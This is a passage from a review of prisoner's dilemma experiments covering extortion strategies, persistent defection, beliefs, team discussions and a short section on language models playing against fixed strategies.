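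These late attempts at cooperation were common in other matches too. In each group, between 52 and 60 per cent of players cooperated at least once after defecting earlier in the same match. Some may have pressed the wrong button or wanted to check that the computer really would defect. But between 24 and 34 per cent made this mistake in at least three of the 13 matches that lasted long enough for it to happen. In a match between two people, the same move would look like an attempt to restore cooperation, so some apparent forgiveness in ordinary experiments may be confusion.

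Subjects also often defected after a run of mutual cooperation. At least two thirds of each group did this at some point, and it became more common with experience in the first two groups. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing and interpret it as a gamble on which round will be the last. A player who guesses right collects 120 points and escapes punishment.

One student in the 2025 sessions took this gamble twice, in matches with δ = 0.85 and an expected length of just under seven rounds. In the first, the student cooperated for five rounds and defected in round 6, which turned out to be the last. In the second, the student again defected in round 6, but the match lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

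Some of Romero and Rosokha's subjects wrote rules to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation, and they too may have been trying to time the end of the game. Romero and Rosokha interpreted these rules as tests of whether the partner could be exploited, but Duffy and colleagues' subjects did much the same even though they already knew their partner couldn't be exploited. Both explanations could be true, since a subject with a human partner has reasons to test the partner and to time the end.

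People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking earned more points and made fewer attempts to cooperate after defecting, but they didn't cooperate more overall. They also appeared to time the end of the game more often, so not every departure from the best reply came from inattention. Among people with lower scores, those who described themselves as patient in daily life cooperated more, although only the value of δ should have mattered. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find the game hard to work out rely on habits from outside the laboratory.

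Experimenters can't use this design to test whether people forgive, because the computer never defects first. For that, they need a program that sometimes defects against a cooperator.

### Extortion strategies

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner, and a player who always defects can do so only by giving up most of the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple rule can outscore its partner and keep more of those gains, which few theorists had expected. Their strategies, called zero-determinant after a step in the proof, enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the partner does.

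An extortionate strategy enforces the relation

player's average − P = χ × (partner's average − P)

where P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as the partner does.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The table shows one such strategy for the standard payoffs and a factor of 3. The "change" column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. Gains are points above the 1 point each player gets when both defect.

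| Result of the last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × partner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Mutual defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is one thirteenth of the number in the last column. Over a long match, the changes must average about zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average about zero too, so the extortioner gains three times as much as the partner. This relation holds however the partner plays, but only approximately in a short match.

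The partner can raise their own score only by raising the extortioner's score three times as much. Someone who always defects against this strategy gets 1 point a round, and so does the extortioner. Someone who always cooperates gets 1.91, while the extortioner defects in four rounds out of eleven and gets 3.73, more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. An extortioner can demand only so much, because the partner's reward for cooperating shrinks towards nothing as the factor grows.

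Setting χ to 1 gives equal scores, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this. A *generous* zero-determinant strategy fixes the ratio of the players' losses relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff R, instead of their gains over P. With a factor of 3, the generous player falls three times as far short of 3 points as the partner does. The player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 2/11 after the partner alone defects, and cooperates with probability 4/11 after mutual defection. The partner's best reply is again to cooperate throughout, but both players then earn 3.

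Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. One adjusts their play to earn more, and so ends up cooperating with the extortioner. The other realises that the extortioner might change strategy, and may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better deal. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner can still give way. This second partner is in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

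### When people refuse to be extorted

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested extortionate and generous strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, which were a strong and a mild version of each strategy, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Since six of them sat in the room together, many probably assumed they were playing each other.

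The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs did. In standard points (10 cents a point), strong extortion averaged 1.92 a round and mild extortion 2.08, while mild generosity averaged 2.35 and strong generosity 2.37. Students cooperated 34 per cent of the time with the extortionate programs and 68 per cent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

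Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

The students may instead have failed to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet the students learned to cooperate with them. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a player who simply reciprocates does well against a generous program without understanding it. Both open with cooperation and then keep cooperating.

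A person who plays tit-for-tat against an extortionate program gets stuck in mutual defection. The program opens with defection, and sooner or later both players defect in the same round. After that, neither will cooperate first. To escape, the person has to cooperate alone, giving up a point for a 54 per cent chance that the strongly extortionate program cooperates in the next round. Few people are likely to discover this quickly.

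Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, obtained the opposite result with the same two strong programs and payoffs. Their 64 students at Zhejiang University in China knew they were playing a fixed computer program for more than 500 rounds. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26.

The generous program earned about the same as in Germany, so the two experiments' results differ almost entirely because people responded differently to extortion. The Chinese students cooperated with the extortionate program 68 per cent of the time, and the rate rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. Yet they earned only 1.70 points a round, compared with 2.75 for those who faced the generous program. After the extortionate program had defected, they cooperated 61 per cent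 of the time. In the German experiment, students cooperated only 22 per cent of the time after a defection by any of the four programs.

The two experiments differed in both length and what subjects knew. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated these differences by adding six groups of 32 students to the original two:

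| Experiment | Rounds | Did subjects know the partner was a program? | Which program earned more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | No | Generous, by a larger margin |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

The German result also appeared in China (second row), so differences between the two groups of students can't be the main explanation. Extra time alone didn't help extortion either, since students who didn't know their partner was a program cooperated less with the extortionate one as the 500 rounds went on. Extortion earned more only when people knew they were playing a program and had time to learn how it responded.

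This information may have affected these students in two ways. People may care less about fairness when the other side is a machine. Wang and colleagues also told the students that the program was fixed, so they had no reason to hope that refusing would get them a better deal. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling subjects that they were facing a person who had committed to a rule in advance, or a program that might change its behaviour.

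Learning explains only part of the effect of match length. Students in the 500-round groups behaved differently from those in the 60-round groups even in their first 60 rounds, perhaps because expecting a long match made them more willing to experiment. Even after 500 rounds, some students hadn't started cooperating more, either because they hadn't found the best reply or because they refused to play it.

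Unlike a fixed rule, a human extortioner can always give way, so the partner has more reason to hold out. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people played each other, and many tried to earn more than their partner. They succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortion-like players outscored their partners but earned less than generous-like players in another treatment, unless a €10 bonus made up the difference.

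Extortion can be profitable when a player has power over a partner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) describes groups in which one member could replace another. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, while the other 16 averaged 22.1 cents. The extortioners' partners tended to cooperate slightly more than the others' partners, perhaps because anyone who resisted risked being replaced.

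### Language models in the subject's place

Researchers have also had language models play against fixed rules. In an early experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner defected once, even if the partner went back to cooperating. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

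In September 2025, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani reported in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* on matches between language models, which they don't name, and 240 fixed strategies. The matches used the standard payoffs and either lasted 50 rounds or continued after each round with probability 0.95. The models did about as well as the best fixed strategies. Singh and colleagues describe the models as nice, ready to retaliate and generous. They counted a defection as forgiven if the player cooperated in the next round, which is closer to what Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency.

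When a cooperative partner switched to defection, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. Cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting only loses points, so the recovery may reflect a failure to adapt as much as a willingness to forgive.

The comparison with people is too weak to support a conclusion. It involved only ten human participants, and Singh and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. They write in their introduction that the models adapted to a switch more slowly than people, but their table shows the models adapting faster, in 3.7 rounds compared with 5.4 for people. They also write that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows a cooperation rate of 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the models.

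## Why some people keep defecting

In the noisy games that Fudenberg and colleagues ran at Harvard, a minority of subjects hardly ever tried to cooperate. The share who chose to defect in more than 85 per cent of their rounds was 12 per cent at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 9 per cent at 2.5 and 16 per cent at 4, or about 26 of the 206 subjects overall. These constant defectors earned about as much as everyone else at a ratio of 2 but clearly less at the two higher ratios, so a desire to make money does not easily explain why they kept defecting there.

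### A belief that defectors rarely test

Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these people wrongly believed their partners would defect no matter what, and never tested that belief. Anyone who expects this has good reason to defect too. Partners who play tit-for-tat or grim trigger then retaliate, so from round 2 onwards the defector sees roughly what they expected and never learns that the same partners would have kept cooperating with a cooperator.

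In a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player makes the best choice given their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the player observes, but they can be wrong about situations that the player's choices prevent. Different players can hold different beliefs, so defectors and cooperators can coexist even if the defectors earn less.

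Constant defectors can only keep beliefs that fit what they see. In a group of tit-for-tat players, every partner opens with cooperation, so a defector would have to give up the belief that everyone always defects. But the defector could still believe that partners cooperate once and then defect regardless, which justifies defection just as well. Grim trigger can persist for a similar reason. People who think that every partner either plays grim trigger or always defects have no reason to be lenient, and if they never forgive, they don't learn that leniency would earn them more.

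Noise makes such beliefs harder to maintain. With one move in eight reversed, a constant defector at a ratio of 4 cooperated by accident about 11 times in a session of roughly 90 rounds. A tit-for-tat partner would usually have cooperated in the next round. But a grim player who had already started punishing wouldn't have, and any cooperation in response could also have been an accident. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore say only that false beliefs can persist for a while in noisy games.

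Their direct evidence is thin. In the games with the higher error rate, subjects overall opened with cooperation 72 per cent of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65 per cent if that partner had opened with defection. Among the persistent defectors, a cooperative partner had no such effect. This fits the idea that they weren't learning from their partners, but people who only wanted to outscore their partners would have behaved the same way. The estimate for persistent defectors is also very imprecise, because they so rarely opened with cooperation.

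### What teams said before they defected

In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) recorded people's reasons by having pairs of students play as teams. Teammates discussed each move in a private chat and had to agree on it, and each received the team's full earnings. At Ohio State University, 58 teams played 6 to 12 matches against other teams, while 104 individuals played the same game alone. The continuation probability δ was 0.9, g and ℓ were both 2.33, and the belief threshold was fairly low, at 0.26.

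Research assistants read the chats and identified each team's plan for each match. In the first match, 32 of the 58 teams planned to defect throughout. Their most common reason, given in 42 per cent of cases, was that they didn't trust the other team. "You know they'll pick D, so let's get 75 instead of 5," one student wrote, referring to the points for mutual defection and for cooperating with a defector. Another 20 per cent considered only the immediate gain. A further 19 per cent discussed how their choice would affect later rounds and still decided to defect.

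Of the 32 teams that started with always defect, 20 had a cooperative plan in their last match, usually grim trigger or a lenient version of it. Sixteen of those 20 never went back to always defect after switching. Only 3 of the 26 teams that started with a cooperative plan ended with always defect. Ten teams planned to defect in every match they played.

Teams that switched had usually realised that mutual cooperation would pay more, but they could not tell their opponents. One team complained that a single sentence to the other side would have been enough. About half the teams that started cooperating on their own hoped the other team would follow their example. Another quarter wanted to find out whether the other team was willing to cooperate.

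A team that leads by example has to cooperate at least twice, because both teams move at the same time and the other team can respond only in the next round. With these payoffs, the leader loses 70 points on the first attempt. If the other team follows at once and both keep cooperating, the leader then gains 30 points a round for an expected nine rounds, a net gain of 200. If the other team keeps defecting and the leader gives up after two attempts, the expected loss is 133 points, allowing for the chance that the match ends first. Leading is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being followed is at least 40 per cent. Escaping from mutual defection takes more confidence than opening a match with cooperation, so a pessimist who starts by defecting has even less reason to test that pessimism later.

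Experience with past partners apparently prompted teams to discuss cooperating, although only 8 per cent of those that switched to cooperation referred to earlier matches. Of the teams that changed their opening move to cooperation, two thirds had just met an opponent that opened with cooperation, while only one third had met one in the match before that. Their last match had also been unusually long, at 17.5 rounds on average.

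Teams may also abandon defection more steadily than individuals do. Between the first and last matches compared, the share in which both sides opened with cooperation rose from 10 to 55 per cent for teams and from 19 to 37 per cent for individuals. After opening with cooperation, individuals switched to defection in the next match 20 per cent of the time, and teams only 9 per cent. This is partly because teammates restrained each other. When they discussed both changing course and staying with mutual cooperation or mutual defection, they changed course only 13 per cent of the time. In another treatment, one person made all the decisions for a silent partner who shared the earnings. These pairs behaved much like individuals, so the difference came from discussion rather than from responsibility for someone else's money.

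### Plans that cover only the first few rounds

Teams seldom worked out a full strategy. Of their conversations about the game, 84 per cent dealt with the current move and only 21 per cent with a strategy. A typical plan was to cooperate a few times, switch to defection if the other team didn't respond, and decide later what to do after that. No team talked about choosing at random.

One team defected in rounds 1 and 2, then cooperated in rounds 3 and 4 to see whether its opponent would follow. It gave up and defected in round 5, when the opponent began to cooperate. It cooperated again in round 6, when the opponent defected, and in round 7, when both cooperated for the first time. Tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect each fit at most four of these seven moves. The team had quite clear reasons for each move, but it wasn't following a rule it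 had chosen in advance.

Cooper and Kagel compared the plans in the chats with the strategy shares that the usual estimation method finds in the same teams' moves:

| Strategy | Chats, matches 1–3 | Estimate from moves, matches 1–3 | Chats, matches 5–7 | Estimate from moves, matches 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 52% | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| Grim trigger and its variants | 31% | 3% | 51% | 9% |
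| Tit-for-tat and its variants, including suspicious tit-for-tat | 16% | 54% | 16% | 66% |

Both methods show defection declining by about 20 percentage points, but their results for the conditional strategies are completely different. Cooper and Kagel explain the difference by saying that teams improvised. A team that planned only to stop cooperating after a defection might later try cooperating again, and its moves would then look like tit-for-tat.

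The labels from the chats are also open to doubt. One team agreed to cooperate until its opponent defected, and the research assistants counted this as grim trigger. But the team didn't say how long the punishment should last, so the plan could equally be an incomplete description of tit-for-tat. Fewer teams may therefore have intended to punish permanently than the labels suggest.

In the strict sense, most of these teams had no strategy. Estimated strategies can still summarise what people do, but they don't show what people had decided before the match. If many players haven't considered whether they will forgive, the dispute over how many use tit-for-tat and how many use grim trigger is partly about decisions they haven't yet made. Improvised choices can also look random, which may explain some of the support for semi-grim. This problem affects always defect less because the whole rule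 fits in one sentence, although some teams abandoned even this plan partway through a match.

Individuals seem to improvise too. Cooper and Kagel cite an experiment by Romero and Rosokha in which people could revise their written strategies during very long matches (δ = 0.98) and made an average of 2.37 changes per match.

### What defectors expect

Distrust was the most common reason for defecting in the chats, but the chats don't show how strongly people distrusted each other or whether they were right to. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, measured expectations directly. About half of their 302 subjects played matches with δ = 7/8, and the rest played matches of exactly eight rounds. In both games g was 1 and ℓ was 1.42. From the fifth match on, after choosing a move in each round, subjects stated the probability that their partner was cooperating in that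 round. They could earn money for accurate answers. The questions had no significant effect on how often subjects cooperated in round 1 once the analysis allowed for experience.

On average, people's expectations were fairly accurate. In the game with a random end, their largest error was in round 1, when they underestimated cooperation by 11 percentage points. Some distrust of strangers is therefore common even among people who cooperate. In that game, 94 per cent of those who thought their partner would probably cooperate did so themselves, compared with 39 per cent of those who thought their partner probably wouldn't.

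Aoyagi and colleagues also worked out which strategies people expected from their partners. They illustrate the method with a player who thinks a partner must be using always defect, always cooperate or grim trigger. Before round 1, the player puts the chance of cooperation at 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent for always defect. In round 1, the player defects and the partner cooperates. A partner using always cooperate would cooperate again in round 2, but one using grim trigger would defect. If the player now puts the chance of cooperation at 10 per cent, the original 60 per cent must have been 6 per cent for always cooperate and 54 per cent for grim trigger.

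They grouped subjects by the strategy that best fitted their moves and estimated the beliefs of each group. For the constant defectors, the two games gave very different results:

| Constant defectors in later matches | Random end, δ = 7/8 | Exactly eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects | 10% | 12% |
| Main belief about partners | All of them always defect | Three quarters cooperate until round 7 |
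| Earnings compared with the best reply to their own beliefs | 100% | 29% |
| Earnings compared with the best reply to actual partners | 77% | 64% |

In the game with a random end, the defectors' choice made sense given what they believed. If every partner always defects, no strategy earns more than defecting. But only about 9 per cent of subjects were constant defectors, so the defectors' mistaken belief substantially reduced their earnings.

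This supports the explanation that Fudenberg and colleagues proposed, though not in its strict form. More than 80 per cent of subjects in this game opened with cooperation, so defectors could see in most matches that their partner didn't always defect. The estimate may exaggerate this error, because it combines beliefs from every round. After round 1, most people who face a constant defector start defecting too, so the defector is right to expect defection from then on.

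As a group, the defectors seem to become more pessimistic with experience. In the early matches, according to the online appendix, they put the probability that the other player would always defect at 59 per cent, and in the later ones at 100 per cent. The group also shrank from 13 to 10 per cent of subjects, so the estimate may have risen only because less pessimistic members started cooperating. The 100 per cent figure comes from only about 14 people and has a standard error of about 25 percentage points.

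Stated beliefs also can't show whether the belief or the behaviour came first. People tend to overestimate how many others act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Subjects who played grim trigger in the game with a random end expected 80 per cent of others to play it too, but the actual share was about 18 per cent. Some defectors may likewise expect others to defect because they would do so themselves.

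A better test is to change what people believe about their partner and see whether their behaviour changes. When Duffy and colleagues told people that their partner was a computer playing grim trigger, many still made unprofitable defections, but almost nobody defected in every match. So doubt about the partner probably explains much relentless defection, though not every unprofitable defection.

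In the eight-round game, mistaken beliefs can't explain why some people always defected. They expected most partners to cooperate until round 7 unless someone defected first. Against such a partner, always defecting earns 2 points in the whole match, while cooperating for five rounds and then defecting earns 7. With a longer list of candidate strategies, the expected partner is instead one who punishes each defection twice. Their exact belief is therefore uncertain, but on either list they expected most partners to start by cooperating. They may not have seen how much more they could earn by cooperating first, or they may have cared more about finishing ahead of their partner, since a player who always defects never finishes behind.

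The rest of the subjects mostly chose well given their beliefs. In the game with a random end, people who played tit-for-tat earned 99 per cent of what the best reply to their beliefs would have earned. Most of Gill and Rosokha's subjects also chose strategies that did well against the ones they expected to face. In their experiment beliefs became more accurate over time, whereas Aoyagi and colleagues found little change in accuracy when matches ended at random.

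### Self-interest or concern for others

If people cooperate because they care about their partners, persistent defectors may simply be less generous, but selfishness alone is a poor explanation because a selfish player would cooperate whenever cooperating earned more. A wish to outscore the partner better explains unprofitable defection, and Kuhlman and Marshello found competitive people who defected against every kind of programmed partner.

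In a companion paper to the Harvard study, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared the same subjects' play with how much they gave in the dictator game. At the three higher ratios, people who gave more to a stranger were no more likely to cooperate, either in round 1 or overall. Generosity wasn't consistently related to forgiveness either. More generous people cooperated more only at a ratio of 1.5, where cooperation was hard to justify as a way of making money.

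They also considered inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal earnings. In the standard model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser extent, earning more. Lenient players risk falling behind a partner who has defected, so the model can't explain why leniency was common.

These results are good evidence that generosity doesn't separate cooperators from defectors when cooperation is profitable. They are weaker evidence about competitiveness, because a person who cares only about money and a person who wants to beat others would both keep everything in a dictator game. The few subjects who almost always defected may also have had a different motive that doesn't show up in the relationship across all subjects.

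Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens used the last round to separate the motives for cooperation, even in matches with a random end. Players moved one after the other and could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. The most common motive was strategic.

If most cooperators would defect once they had nothing more to gain from cooperating, they aren't necessarily kinder than the defectors. Both groups may want to earn as much as they can and differ only in what they expect from a partner. That also fits the team discussions, in which the same pairs of students moved from distrust to cooperation within an hour or two. They are unlikely to have become more generous in that time. Cooper and Kagel also found that teams who led by example usually talked about sending a message and seldom about kindness.

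Some people seem to care about more than their own earnings. Aoyagi and colleagues found a small group of unconditional cooperators who expected about 80 per cent of their partners to cooperate unconditionally. Given this belief, they could have earned the most by always defecting, but they chose the strategy that earned the least. Concern for their partners would explain this choice. But there were only about seven of them, so they can't account for much of the cooperation in the experiment.

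### Intelligence, trust and attitudes to risk

In a survey published in 2018, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no reliable evidence that personal traits affect cooperation when cooperation can be an equilibrium. The traits included gender, altruism, intelligence, patience and attitudes to risk. Some experiments had found effects, but these effects weren't consistent across experiments.

Newer evidence contradicts this conclusion most clearly for intelligence. In experiments published in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into higher- and lower-scoring groups based on an intelligence test, then had each group play repeated games among its own members. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more as they gained experience. The difference disappeared when the continuation probability was low, so intelligent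 people weren't simply more cooperative by nature.

Cooper and Kagel note that people with higher scores were less likely to defect after mutual cooperation. A single such lapse can end cooperation for the rest of a match, and frequent lapses make cooperation less rewarding for everyone in the group. Some members of a lower-scoring group may give up on cooperation because of other people's mistakes. This could also explain earlier null results, since most experiments mix people of different ability, so everyone faces similar partners and a person's own score matters less. It also fits Gill and Rosokha's finding of no effect when a computer carried out subjects' strategies.

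Caution about risk explains very little of the persistent defection, even though a player who opens with cooperation might meet a defector. Aoyagi and colleagues measured risk attitudes by having subjects decide how many boxes to collect. Each box added to their earnings, but one contained a bomb that would destroy everything they had collected. In the game with a random end, subjects who took more boxes were no more likely to open with cooperation. In the eight-round game, taking ten more boxes went with an increase of only about 2 percentage points in the likelihood of opening with cooperation.

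Trust is a more promising explanation, since the more trusting of Gill and Rosokha's subjects learned to cooperate as they gained experience. This fits the team discussions, where distrust was the most common reason to defect, and suggests how a trait could keep some people defecting. Trusting people try cooperation sooner and so find out earlier whether partners reciprocate, while distrustful people may go through a whole session without seeing what a steady cooperator would have earned. But general trust in others is itself close to a belief about how partners will behave, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of personality from the effect of beliefs.
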